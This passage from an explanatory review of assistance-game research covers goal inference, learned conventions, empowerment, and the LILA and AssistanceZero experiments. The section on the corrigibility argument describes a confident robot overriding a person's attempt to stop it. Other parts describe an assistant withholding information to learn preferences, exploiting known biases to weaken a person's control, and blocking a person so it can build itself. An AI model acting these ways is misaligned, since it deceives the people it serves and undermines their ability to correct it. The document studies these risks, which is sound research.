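| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

A hundred people who judged the puzzle cases gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67, and their judgments correlated closely with the assistant's. But these people only watched and rated, and the partner the assistant helped was a program that followed the joint plan, so the assistant's model of its partner was close to correct by design. The assistant also never asks questions, an ability Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave to future work.

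The assistant should infer the person's goal only from the person's choices, even though the joint plan also covers its own actions. If it counted its own actions as evidence, an assistant that had done nothing so far would conclude that the person wants something that requires no help, and would go on doing nothing.

### Why strangers may not share a convention

In the block task, the shapes suggest what each move should mean, but other signals are arbitrary. Suppose the cook can tap the counter once or twice. One tap could mean lemons and two taps could mean plums, or the other way round. Either convention earns the full reward if both partners use it, and neither partner gains by abandoning it alone. Both are therefore optimal solutions to the same game, and the reward gives no basis for choosing between them.

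If the cook and the robot have learned different conventions, the robot brings the wrong fruit every time and earns −1, whereas it would average 0 by ignoring the taps and guessing. The number of possible conventions also grows quickly with the number of signals and goals. Ten signals can be matched to ten goals in more than 3.6 million ways, so two pairs of agents that trained separately are unlikely to learn the same convention by chance.

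Strangers can still coordinate if one solution, called a Schelling focal point, stands out to both of them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives the example of noon as a default time to meet. In the block task, the focal point is what the person would do when working alone. Ordinary language also gives strangers many shared conventions. Taps on a counter have no such convention, so a robot should treat their meaning as unknown, along with the person's goal, and either ask or risk a mistake the first time.

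### Learning a convention over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study whether a pair can learn to coordinate by playing repeatedly. In each round, the human sees a new goal and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the goal, and responds. Both then see their shared reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The measure of success over $T$ rounds is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\right)\max_{\pi_H,\pi_R}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi_H,\pi_R)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

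This is the gap between the reward that the pair earned and about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same goals. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for both players that keep the gap from growing faster than $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average gap per round therefore shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the pair earns at least about 63% of the best fixed pair's reward.

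The human's algorithm calculates a good policy for both players and follows its own part. It rarely changes this policy, which gives the assistant time to learn from the rewards how to respond well to each human action. The assistant can use any standard algorithm that adapts quickly when the best response changes.

The 63% is a limit on what any efficient algorithm can guarantee. Suppose the human has only $k$ signals, and each assistant action satisfies some of the goals. Choosing the assistant's response to each signal then amounts to choosing $k$ sets that together cover as many goals as possible, which is a classic hard problem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this to prove that, unless RP = NP, no algorithm with polynomial running time per round can guarantee a larger share with a gap that grows appreciably slower than $T$ and only polynomially with the size of the game. If RP =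 NP, every problem in NP would have a fast randomized algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt.

The players can learn faster if they agree on a code beforehand. They share a table that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, and a random string of actions that means "a new policy follows". When the human's algorithm changes its plan, the human plays the string and then the actions that encode the assistant's new policy. With ten actions each and 10,000 rounds, the string takes eight rounds and the policy another ten. Because the players draw the string at random after the sequence of goals is fixed, the chance that it appears by accident during normal play is at most 1 in 10,000. With this code, the gap grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors.

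These guarantees hold only if the human runs the prescribed algorithm, the assistant sees the true reward after every round, and the sequence of goals doesn't depend on what the players do. A real cook wouldn't run such an algorithm. If the goals can react to the players, there is a game with three goals and two signals in which every learning pair falls at least a sixth of a point per round short of the full reward of the best fixed policies. That is a worst case, with goals chosen to defeat the players, but people's wishes also change in response to the help they get.

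### People who are still learning what they like

In these models, even a person who is teaching the robot already knows the goal. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who find out what they like only by trying it. In each round, a simulated person suggests one of four options, and the robot chooses that option or another. The chosen option succeeds or fails with a fixed but unknown probability, and the person experiences the result. The robot sees the person's suggestions but never the results.

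Chan and colleagues trained robots to help several kinds of learner over 50 rounds. They also tested a robot trained to assume that the person already knows the best option and only sometimes makes a mistake. The table shows how many successes each robot added or lost compared with no help.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot with the correct model | Robot that assumes the person already knows |
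|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with some random tries | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Same option after a success, another after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Options that could still turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that ignored the person's learning did worse than no help for every learner but one. A proof in the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose someone's first taste of a good dish is disappointing, so they keep suggesting a different one. A robot that always picks the most frequent suggestion assumes the person already knows which dish is better, and keeps serving the other dish. The person never tries the good dish again, so their later suggestions reinforce the robot's mistake. A robot that knows the person is learning can occasionally serve something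 they haven't suggested.

People who learn well on their own aren't always the easiest to help. A person who switches options after every failure never settles on the best one when working alone, but the robot can infer from each suggestion whether the last choice succeeded. With a robot that correctly modeled how they choose, this person fell about 3.5 successes short of always choosing the best option, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner.

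Having the correct model of the person matters here too. Most of the robots did harm when paired with at least one kind of learner they hadn't trained with. The robot trained with the learner in the first row improved results for all four weaker learners, so some human models carry over better than others. All the learners were simple programs, and Chan and colleagues name the lack of realistic human behaviour as a major limitation.

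### People with unknown biases

A person can also know what they want and still choose badly in a consistent way. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) built an assistant that infers a person's biases together with their goal. The assistant gives advice, and the person decides whether to take it.

In one task, an assistant helps simulated tourists plan a day trip from 100 sights. About half of the tourists have an anchoring bias and refuse to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant unaware of this bias could mistake the refusal for dislike of the sight, but one that allows for it can suggest sights closer to the route first. After 11 interactions, the assistant that inferred whether each tourist had the bias did better than versions that assumed all or none of them did.

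In the other task, managing a shop's stock, simulated managers who were too optimistic or pessimistic about demand scored 124 alone and 186 with advice. A system that watched the manager for a while and then took over scored 166, and one that was told the true goal and made every decision scored 188. De Peuter and Kaski attribute part of the benefit to the person's ability to reject bad advice, which a system that acts alone can't rely on.

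In both tasks, the assistant's model included the same biases as the simulated people. Helping real people would be harder because nobody has listed their biases. De Peuter and Kaski cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer can't always separate a person's biases from their goals. For example, a cook who wants lemons and picks correctly 90% of the time behaves exactly like one who wants plums and picks wrongly 90% of the time. The assistant can't tell them apart by collecting more data, so it has to start with some assumption about which errors people make. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit them to weaken that person's control.

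### The argument that uncertainty makes assistants safe

Researchers also study assistance games as an approach to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues credit papers by Hadfield-Menell and others from 2016 and 2017 with showing that an optimal assistant would avoid misalignment with human values. The core of the argument has three premises:

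1. The assistant's only objective is the person's reward, and it is uncertain what that reward depends on.
2. What the person does, including answering questions and stopping the assistant, carries information about the reward.
3. An assistant that uses this information can expect a higher reward than one that ignores or blocks it.

If they hold, the assistant gains by asking and by accepting correction, so its designers don't need to add obedience as a separate rule.

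The fruit example shows how much it gains. Suppose a robot believes with probability $p$ that the cook wants lemons, and is about to add them to a dish. The cook can stop it, which leaves a payoff of 0, but makes the wrong call a fraction $e$ of the time. The robot earns $2p-1$ on average if it goes ahead regardless, and $p-e$ if it lets the cook stop it. The benefit of accepting correction is

$$(p-e)-(2p-1) = (1-p)-e$$

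The robot's gain from accepting correction is its chance of being wrong minus the cook's. If the robot's chance of being right, $p$, is 0.7 and the cook errs 5% of the time, the gain is 0.25.

One objection is that this reason to defer disappears once the robot is confident. At $p$ = 0.99, accepting correction from the same cook lowers the robot's expected payoff by 0.04. If the cook stops it, the robot still gives lemons a probability of 84%, so it treats the interruption as a likely mistake.

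A defender can reply that if both numbers are accurate, the cook is better off when the robot carries on. The other main objection is that the numbers may not be accurate. The trusting robot was 95% sure of plums because its human model was wrong, and it could not have detected the error from its own calculation. The literal robot in the block task had both problems. It started out fairly confident, and its model gave the person's correction too little weight to change its plan.

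Designers can also make the assistant uncertain about the human model by including different values of β, possible biases and the possibility that the true goal isn't on its list. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* notes that a robot would typically lose confidence and stop acting if it saw behaviour that no goal on its list explained. Adding this uncertainty makes unwarranted confidence less likely, but the assistant still grows more certain as it sees more evidence, and it can settle on the wrong answer if its model leaves out the true explanation. Pragmatic reasoning lets the person correct the robot whatever its starting belief, but the proof covers only action-separable games in which the person teaches.

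The designers could also require the robot to stop whenever the cook tells it to, whatever it believes. This protects the cook if the robot's model of the cook is faulty, though the cook will stop some good actions by mistake. But the robot then obeys because of the rule, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. De Peuter and Kaski's advisory assistant is a milder version, since the person takes every action.

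### Helping without guessing the goal

A rival approach avoids inferring the goal and tries to keep as many options open to the person as possible. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, measure those options by empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A_1,\dots,A_T)} I(A_1,\dots,A_T;\, S_T \mid s)$$

The right-hand side is the most information that the person's next $T$ actions could carry about the resulting state. If every action has a predictable result, this is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach, so eight reachable states give an empowerment of 3 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would open a door to a new room, but not a second door to the same room or a door too small for the person to use.

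Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference in a simulated grid where heavy blocks trap a person in a corner or the centre and the robot can move the blocks.

| Assistant | Person in the corner reaches the goal | Person in the centre reaches the goal | Average steps from the centre, if successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 100% | 2.6 |
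| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square | 90% | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference was better when the list of goals was short and contained the right one. Otherwise, the robot sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, and because they had stopped moving, the robot learned nothing more and left the block there. This breaks the second premise of the alignment argument, because the robot's mistake made the person's behaviour uninformative. The empowering robot had no mistaken belief to act on, but the person took longer to reach the goal.

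Empowerment gives every option equal value, including ones nobody wants. For example, unlocking a medicine cabinet increases a toddler's empowerment. Empowerment is also hard to calculate in large environments, so for a study in which people tried to land a simulated spacecraft, Du and colleagues replaced it with a rough measure of how widely the possible outcomes varied. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and people landed it more often.

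*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) criticizes that measure because it is hard to scale up and doesn't necessarily help people reach their actual goals. It proposes "effective empowerment", which measures how much the person's actions influence the future given how they currently behave, rather than the most influence they could have. The assistant can learn to estimate this from experience, without a model of the person's goals.

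The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the reward people achieve on average. The proof assumes that people are noisily rational, that they can eventually reach every state, and that their rewards are spread evenly over all possible states. The last assumption is strong, since most cooks are more likely to want flour in the bowl than on the floor. An assistant that knows such preferences can help more directly, but it then relies again on a model of what people want.

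Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in future work. For example, if the robot has put a block on the goal and the person is waiting beside it, switching to empowerment would make the robot move the block away.

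## Experiments with an assistant trained beside an artificial partner

A designer who can't write down an accurate model of how people behave can let the assistant learn one from practice. People would be the best practice partners, but a neural network may need millions of games, more than people could play. Woodward and colleagues therefore trained their assistant with a second network, which knows the goal and plays the person's part. The two networks start with random weights, improve together and always receive the same reward. After training, a person takes the second network's place.

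Woodward and colleagues presented this method, called LILA, in 2019, and the AAAI conference published the paper in April 2020. A shorter companion paper describes the same idea with a "helper" and a "prime" agent that gather objects together.

### The game

In most of the experiments, the principal and the assistant move around a five-by-five grid that holds ten objects of two kinds. At each step, each agent moves one square or stays still. An agent that enters a square with an object collects it. Both agents gain 1 point if the object is of the target kind and lose 1 point if it isn't, whichever of them collected it. The game ends after ten steps, and the next one has a new layout and may have a different target.

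The principal can see which kind of object is the target. The assistant can see the objects and the principal but gets no messages or reward signal during the game. It isn't given the principal's actions either, so it has to infer them from how the grid changes. It keeps what it learns about the target in a memory that starts blank in every game.

Woodward and colleagues deliberately left out a message channel. Agents that can send each other symbols tend to invent codes that people find hard to interpret, and the researchers hoped people would find movements easier to use. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, had already observed that agents without a language began to point and to guide each other. Their method for training the agents needed a differentiable simulator, in which the program can calculate how a small change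 in an action would alter the result. LILA requires only playing the game and recording the rewards, and its assistants also went on to play with people.

### How the two networks learn

The first of the study's two models uses Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict how much reward will follow each action. Let $Q_i(o, a, h)$ be agent $i$'s prediction of the total future reward if it takes action $a$ after seeing $o$, where $h$ is its memory of the game so far. Training reduces this loss, where $N = 2$ is the number of agents:

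$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t}\left[y^i_t - Q_i(o^i_t, a^i_t, h^i_t)\right]^2$$

$$y^i_t = r_t + \gamma \max_a Q_i(o^i_{t+1}, a, h^i_{t+1})$$

The target value $y^i_t$ is the reward received plus the network's prediction for the rest of the game. Suppose the assistant predicts 2.5 points for stepping left. It steps left, collects a lemon for 1 point and now predicts 2 more. Ignoring the discount, the target is 3, so training raises the prediction for that step. The trained agent takes the action with the highest prediction.

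The shared reward makes these predictions hard to learn. If the assistant stands still while the principal collects a lemon, the assistant's target value for standing still goes up by 1, but in another game the principal collects nothing at that moment and standing still brings no reward. The assistant's network has to predict this difference without information about what the principal is about to do. The principal's behaviour also changes throughout training, so correct predictions can become wrong.

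The second model deals with part of this problem by making one prediction for the pair, which it divides into three terms:

$$Q = V(o^P, h^P, o^A, h^A) + \mathrm{Adv}_P(o^P, a^P, h^P) + \mathrm{Adv}_A(o^A, a^A, h^A)$$

$P$ is the principal and $A$ is the assistant. The shared value $V$ is the reward the pair can expect if both agents act well from now on. Each advantage, $\mathrm{Adv}$, measures how much worse an action is than that agent's best available action. The squared error now applies to the sum. When the principal collects a lemon, the principal's term can account for the point, so the assistant's term only has to account for what the assistant did.

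$V$ uses both agents' observations, including the target, but only during training. After training, each agent calculates the advantage of each action from its own observations and memory, and chooses the action with the highest advantage. A person can therefore replace the principal without the assistant having to know the target.

Adding the advantages assumes that the two agents' actions affect future reward independently. This assumption fails if, for example, both head for the same lemon, because only one can collect it. Woodward and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false in general and use it as an approximation.

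Experiment 4, in which the agents see images instead of a simple code for each square, required the second model because most training runs with the first model collapsed, with the joint reward falling below 0.1. The second model lowered the failure rate only from 75% to 64%, though its failed runs collapsed sooner, after 5.6 hours on average instead of 9.7. The ten pairs in the published results averaged 4.6 points, so they can't include collapsed pairs, and the results show only how the method performs when training succeeds. At a failure rate of 64%, getting ten successful runs takes about 28 attempts.

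Part of the difficulty may be that both networks change at the same time. Unlike the algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, LILA doesn't keep the principal's side stable while the assistant adapts.

### Learning from a single move

Woodward and colleagues trained ten pairs for each experiment. In all but experiment 3, the test tasks were new, but only in the layout of the objects, since there were only two possible targets. None of the experiments tested whether an assistant could learn a kind of goal it had never encountered.

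In experiment 1, both agents could see the whole grid. Part A had no penalty for moving, while part B deducted 0.4 points for each move by the principal. The table gives the average joint reward, with the assistant's contribution in brackets.

| Pair | 1A: free movement | 1B: principal's moves cost 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal with an assistant that sees the target | 4.9 (2.4) | 4.0 (4.0) |
| Principal with the LILA assistant | 4.6 (1.3) | 3.6 (3.2) |
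| Principal with an assistant that has no memory | 4.1 (0.0) | 2.0 (1.3) |
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |

In experiment 1A, an assistant that knew the target added 0.9 points to what the principal could earn alone, and the LILA assistant added 0.6. Help made a much bigger difference in experiment 1B, where the LILA assistant added 2.4 of a possible 2.8 points and did nearly all the collecting.

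In one example game from 1B, the assistant identifies the target after a single move by the principal. In another, it identifies the target because the principal doesn't move at all. This second inference works only if the assistant knows when this principal would have moved, and a person who stopped to think would give the same signal by accident.

The results for the assistant without memory show that the other assistants were learning during the game. In 1A, the assistant without memory moved on 80% of steps but never collected an object, so the pair did no better than the principal alone. It contributed something in 1B, perhaps because seeing the grid at a single step can be enough there. Both agents start in the centre, so the assistant can see whether the principal has left without remembering earlier steps.

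### Following and asking without words

In Experiment 2, each agent could see only one square in every direction. All the objects lay around the edge of the grid, so neither agent could see any from its starting position in the centre. In the example games, the assistant walks beside the principal for two or three steps until the principal's choice of object reveals the target, then leaves to collect the rest. The pairs averaged 4.7 points, of which the assistant contributed 1.9.

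Woodward and colleagues interpret this as seeking information, and the assistant's behaviour fits that description. But following required little extra walking, since the assistant had to go to the edge anyway. The researchers report no score for a principal alone or for an informed assistant in this experiment, so it's unclear how much the information helped. Agents can learn to follow a knowledgeable partner from reward alone in other settings too. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a paper about agents that imitate experts, describes a 2017 experiment in which agents learned to find and follow an expert through a maze of four rooms, and then did the same in a maze of nine.

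Experiment 3 gave the assistant a reason to ask. The grid was a small L-shaped corridor with one object, and each agent could again see only one square away. In half the games the assistant could see whether the object was worth collecting, and in the other half only the principal could find out. The principal didn't know which kind of game it was in, and it lost 0.1 points for each move it made.

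The trained pairs developed this exchange:

1. An assistant that doesn't know whether to collect the object steps into the principal's field of view.
2. The principal moves until it can see the object.
3. If the object is worth collecting, the principal moves one step closer to it. Otherwise it stays where it is.
4. The assistant collects the object or leaves it, depending on what the principal did.

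The rewards explain why this is worthwhile. Suppose the object is worth collecting half of the time. An uninformed assistant then averages 0 whether it collects the object or not, while an informed one averages 0.5. If the principal takes one step to see the object and a second to say yes, it loses an average of 0.15 points per answer. Answering only when asked, in half of the games, reduces its average loss to about 0.08 points per game, half of what it would lose by always volunteering the answer. These figures fit the published averages, in which the assistant earned 0.5 and the principal lost 0.1, for a joint reward of 0.4.

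Woodward and colleagues trained and tested the networks on the same eight tasks, the only ones possible, so the networks could have memorised what to do in each. In one example game, the assistant wanders into the principal's view late in the game, when it already knows that the object is bad, and the principal doesn't respond. The movement apparently counts as a question only early in the game. A person has no way of knowing about such habits, though starting the agents at different points in the game might prevent them.

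No human took part in this experiment. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) cite it in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* as an example of questions and answers that emerge from solving an assistance game. But when they discuss which human strategies are plausible, they assume that people are unlikely to signal through actions that have real consequences. The principal's answer in experiment 3 is such an action, since each step loses the principal points. A person who stood still to avoid losing points would be telling the assistant to leave the object.

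Emmons and colleagues also prove that if a person simply chooses whatever looks best at the moment, the best assistant may need to withhold information to find out what they prefer. For example, a cook who always takes the freshest fruit reveals nothing about whether they prefer lemons or plums. A robot could find out by hiding which fruit is freshest. It would not have this reason to hide anything if the cook had a separate way to tell it their preferences.

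### The test with people

In experiment 4 the objects were lemons and plums, and the agents saw the grid as small colour images centred on themselves. Ten people unfamiliar with the research were paired with the ten trained assistants. After ten practice games of each kind, each person played 20 games with the assistant and 20 alone, in random order. The instructions explained that the assistant had to learn from the player which fruit to harvest, but gave no advice on how to teach it.

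| Players | Joint reward | From the principal | From the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained principal and assistant | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Person and assistant | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Trained principal alone | 3.9 | 3.9 | – |
| Person alone | 3.8 | 3.8 | – |

People scored 0.4 points more with the assistant than without it, a statistically significant gain (above 99% confidence) in a test on each participant's change in score. They gained less than the artificial principal, which scored 0.7 points more with its partner. People and the artificial principal did about equally well alone, so weaker play doesn't explain the difference.

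Woodward and colleagues traced the difference to games in which the assistant collected only the wrong kind of fruit. This happened in 12% of the games with people (about 24 of 200). Without those games, the average rose to 4.7, which was statistically indistinguishable from the trained pair's 4.6. They concluded that the assistants coordinated with people as well as with their training partners but sometimes misread which fruit a person wanted.

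Leaving out those games is a reasonable way to look for the cause. If people and assistants had also got in each other's way, for example by chasing the same fruit, the remaining games would probably still have fallen short of 4.6. But 4.7 doesn't measure how well the assistant performs with people, because the researchers left out games based on how they ended. Removing the games in which the assistant collected only wrong fruit is bound to raise the average. The remaining games may also have had easier layouts or players with clearer movements. A new user can't skip the games that will go wrong, so they can expect a score of 4.2.

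A fairer comparison would apply the same filter to the trained pairs' games, or measure how well the assistant coordinates with people when it is told the target, but the paper reports neither. The 12% may also understate how often the assistants misread people, because it excludes games in which an assistant started with the wrong fruit and then switched.

The published averages also give a rough idea of how much a wrong guess lowers the score. If 88% of the games average 4.7 and all games average 4.2, the other 12% average about 0.5. People scored 3.8 alone, so a correct guess gains about 0.9 points and a wrong one loses about 3.3. People would therefore be better off alone if the assistant guessed wrong in more than about 21% of games. *MindZero* (2026), which trains a helper for a block-building game, describes the same trade-off between waiting too long to help much and committing early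 to the wrong goal, which can incur large penalties.

This calculation also shows that the assistants learned from people. An assistant that picked one of the two fruits at random would be wrong half the time, and the pair would average about 2.6, well below what people scored alone. Woodward and colleagues put a playable version of the game online and invite visitors to collect the wrong fruit on purpose. Since the assistant can learn the goal only from the player's movements, it should then collect the wrong fruit too.

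Ten participants are enough to detect an average benefit when each person plays both with and without the assistant. Using ten separately trained assistants also makes it unlikely that one lucky training run produced the result. But if each person played with a different assistant, a bad result could be due to either the person or the assistant. Ten people can't represent the range of ways people might play. The practice games also gave these ten a chance to adapt to their assistant before the test began.

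Having only two possible goals is a more serious limitation. If the person wants either lemons or plums, the assistant can often tell which after seeing them collect one fruit. An assistant learning where a family keeps 40 kitchen items needs many pieces of information and has to decide which to ask about. Laidlaw and colleagues describe earlier assistance games, including this one, as having around ten or fewer possible goals, small grids and unrealistic tasks such as collecting lemons. When they tried standard reinforcement learning with a recurrent network in their Minecraft game, the assistant did not help at all. They attribute this partly to noise in the shared reward, the same problem the second LILA model was meant to reduce.

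The small grid also left little room for improvement, since people could already collect most of the fruit alone. And because moving carried no penalty in experiment 4, they could show the assistant what they wanted by playing, whereas someone who asks a robot to unload the dishwasher wants to avoid doing that work. Experiment 1B, which penalized the principal's moves, is closer to this situation, but it had no human participants.

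Later work supports the narrower finding that agents can learn from people's movements without training on human data. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), an overview of research at DeepMind, reports that agents trained beside artificial experts could learn new behaviour from a single human demonstration. However, those agents learned to copy a route and didn't have to help the person who demonstrated it.

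### Habits that only one partner knows

Woodward and colleagues attribute the misread games to co-adaptation, saying that the assistant had learned to interpret its training partner and that people behaved differently. They don't report what people did in those games, so some errors may instead come from players who hesitated or collected the wrong fruit.

The clearest example of co-adaptation is in experiment 2, where both agents took their first step in the same direction, but that direction differed between training runs. The layout plausibly explains this habit. Neither agent can see an object at the start, so all four directions are equally good, but they need to stay within sight of each other. If one steps left and the other right, they are two squares apart and can no longer see each other. Stepping in the same direction avoids this. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot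 Coordination* (2021) gives a similar example, in which robots learn to avoid each other by swerving left or right. When robots from separate training runs meet, they crash half the time.

Woodward and colleagues observed these habits but didn't report scores for an assistant paired with a principal from another run. Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, made that kind of comparison for agents whose only task was to communicate. In a simple version, a sender had to convey one of five meanings with one of ten signals. Pairs that had trained together succeeded 97% of the time, but success fell to 15% when the researchers swapped partners between pairs. A receiver that always guessed the most common meaning would have been right 44% of the time.

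The agents did better with strangers when each signal carried a different penalty that every agent knew. Senders then had a reason to use the signals with the lowest penalties for the most common meanings, and success with new partners rose to 58%. Communicating with strangers was harder when the agents used body movements instead of the ten signals. An observer watching unfamiliar agents did no better than guessing the most common of five meanings, but it reached 76% when the researchers gave it the energy required for each movement.

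A ranking by cost wouldn't help with lemons and plums if both are equally common targets. But in the fruit game, collecting a lemon earns a point only for someone who wants lemons, so an assistant can learn what a stranger wants from what they collect, without a shared code. This may be why the assistants usually understood people in experiment 4, and it gives less reason to expect that the signals in experiment 3 would also be understood.

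Woodward and colleagues propose training each assistant with a population of principals, so that it can't rely on the habits of one. Another possible remedy is to make arbitrary habits fail during training. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, do this by using symmetries of the game. In experiment 2, for example, the trainer could rotate the grid at random for one of the agents, so that "always start left" would no longer bring them to the same square. The assistant would have to watch which way the principal went and follow, which also works with a principal it hasn't trained with.

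More recent work gives some support to training with varied partners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents trained against a diverse set of players learned to adapt to each one during a game, although those agents had their own interests and weren't assistants. Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025), in *Assistax*, apply the population idea to simulated robots that feed, wash or scratch a person. They first train a robot and a simulated person together on a shared reward, much as in LILA, then discard the robot and keep the person. Repeating this gives them 630 simulated people per task, who differ in their disabilities, their habits and how firmly or quickly they like the robot to move. A new robot trains with some of these people and is tested with others. It still does worse with unfamiliar people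 with new combinations of preferences, but the gap shrinks considerably when the training partners resemble those in the test.

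## Experiments with a partner model fitted to human play

Laidlaw and colleagues based their simulated person on recordings of people playing, whereas the network that played the principal in LILA was trained without data from human play. They also kept the simulated person's behaviour fixed while the assistant trained, so the two couldn't develop conventions that only they shared. However, this made the assistant depend on how well a few recordings represented other people.

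### The building task

The task takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The person sees a transparent blueprint of a house. The assistant sees the blocks and what the person does with them, but not the blueprint. The building area has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, and each can hold one of ten block types, including air. At each step, a player can wait, move, place a block or break one. Across all locations and block types, there are more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any given moment.

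The reward is based on edit distance, the smallest number of blocks that the players would still have to place or break to finish the house. If $d(s, \theta)$ is the distance before a step and $d(s', \theta)$ the distance after it, the shared reward is

$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

A correct action earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1.

The houses come from a collection that people built for an earlier study, and Laidlaw and colleagues set some aside for testing. The figure of $10^{400}$ goals is the number of possible arrangements of blocks, few of which look like a house. Real houses have walls, floors and roofs, so an assistant can infer a lot about the rest of a house from one part. Some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, require little knowledge of the plan, while adding decorations requires a lot.

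This assistant can't ask questions in words. It learns by watching the person build and from the person's corrections, such as breaking a block the assistant placed.

### Why standard reinforcement learning failed

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried training an assistant with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant trained alongside a simulated person who imitated the recorded players. The table shows averages over 1,000 games with test houses. "Human actions" is the number of blocks the simulated person placed or broke.

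| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

An untrained assistant places blocks at random, and nearly all of them are wrong. If it stands still, the person keeps building and both players collect the reward. Early in training, the assistant therefore mainly learns that building loses points, so it builds almost nothing. Learning that well-informed building increases the reward is much harder, because the shared reward is noisy, as in LILA, and even a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong.

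The best version of PPO had no memory. It was trained with an extra signal for choosing the right type of block and a reward that counted only the assistant's own actions, which removed the noise from the person's actions. With only one of these two changes, the assistant built between 0% and 3.5% of the house.

Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous. Under a shared reward, a block counts the same whoever places it, but if only the assistant's blocks count, the assistant gains by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself. The paper doesn't report that this happened. Its assistant built only 7% of a house, so it was hardly capable of taking over, but a more capable one might be.

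### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves before choosing one. Simulating a move means working out what situation follows and what reward it brings. In chess, the rules determine both. In the building game, the next situation depends on what the person does and the reward depends on a house that the assistant can't see, so AssistanceZero has to predict both.

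A single network with a memory of the game so far produces four outputs:

- the policy, a probability for each of the assistant's possible actions;
- the value, an estimate of the total future reward;
- the goal, a probability for each block type at each location in the finished house;
- the next human action, a probability for everything the person could do next.

The goal output is the assistant's belief. It needs 11,000 probabilities, ten for each location, instead of one for each of the $10^{400}$ goals. These are enough because each block contributes to the reward separately. If the assistant believes an empty location should hold stone with probability 0.8 and stay empty with probability 0.2, placing stone there earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average.

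Each round of the search then runs as follows:

1. Starting from the present situation, the search picks the assistant action with the highest score.
2. It draws a human action at random from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the resulting arrangement of blocks and estimates the reward from the goal probabilities.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't examined before, where the network supplies new predictions and an estimate of the future reward.
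5. It uses the total to update the average result of every action along the way.

The score in the first step is

$$Q(h, a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{b} N(h, b)}}{1 + N(h, a)}$$

$Q(h, a)$ is the average result of action $a$ after history $h$, $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the network's policy, and $N(h, a)$ is how many times the search has tried the action. The second term favours actions to which the policy gives high probability but which the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets the term's weight. After 100 rounds, the assistant usually takes the action that the search tried most often.

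The search can also lead the assistant to watch the person before building, because each simulated human action changes the goal probabilities and can make later building more accurate. AssistanceZero scores the assistant's action with the probabilities from before the step and the person's action with those from after it, because only the person's action gives new information about the house.

Training alternates between playing games with the search and adjusting the network to reduce a loss with five parts. For each step of a game, the loss is

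$$\begin{aligned} L = {} & \lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{\text{search}} \,\|\, \pi\big) + \lambda_2 \big(V - G\big)^2 - \lambda_3 \log b(\theta) \\ & + \lambda_4 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(b \,\|\, b_{\text{old}}\big) - \lambda_5 \log \hat{p}(a^H) \end{aligned}$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and each λ is a weight. The first part trains the policy to match the search's choices. The second trains the value $V$ to match $G$, the discounted reward that the pair later earned. The third rewards the network for giving a high probability to the true house, which is available in training but not to the assistant. The fifth does the same for the person's actual next action.

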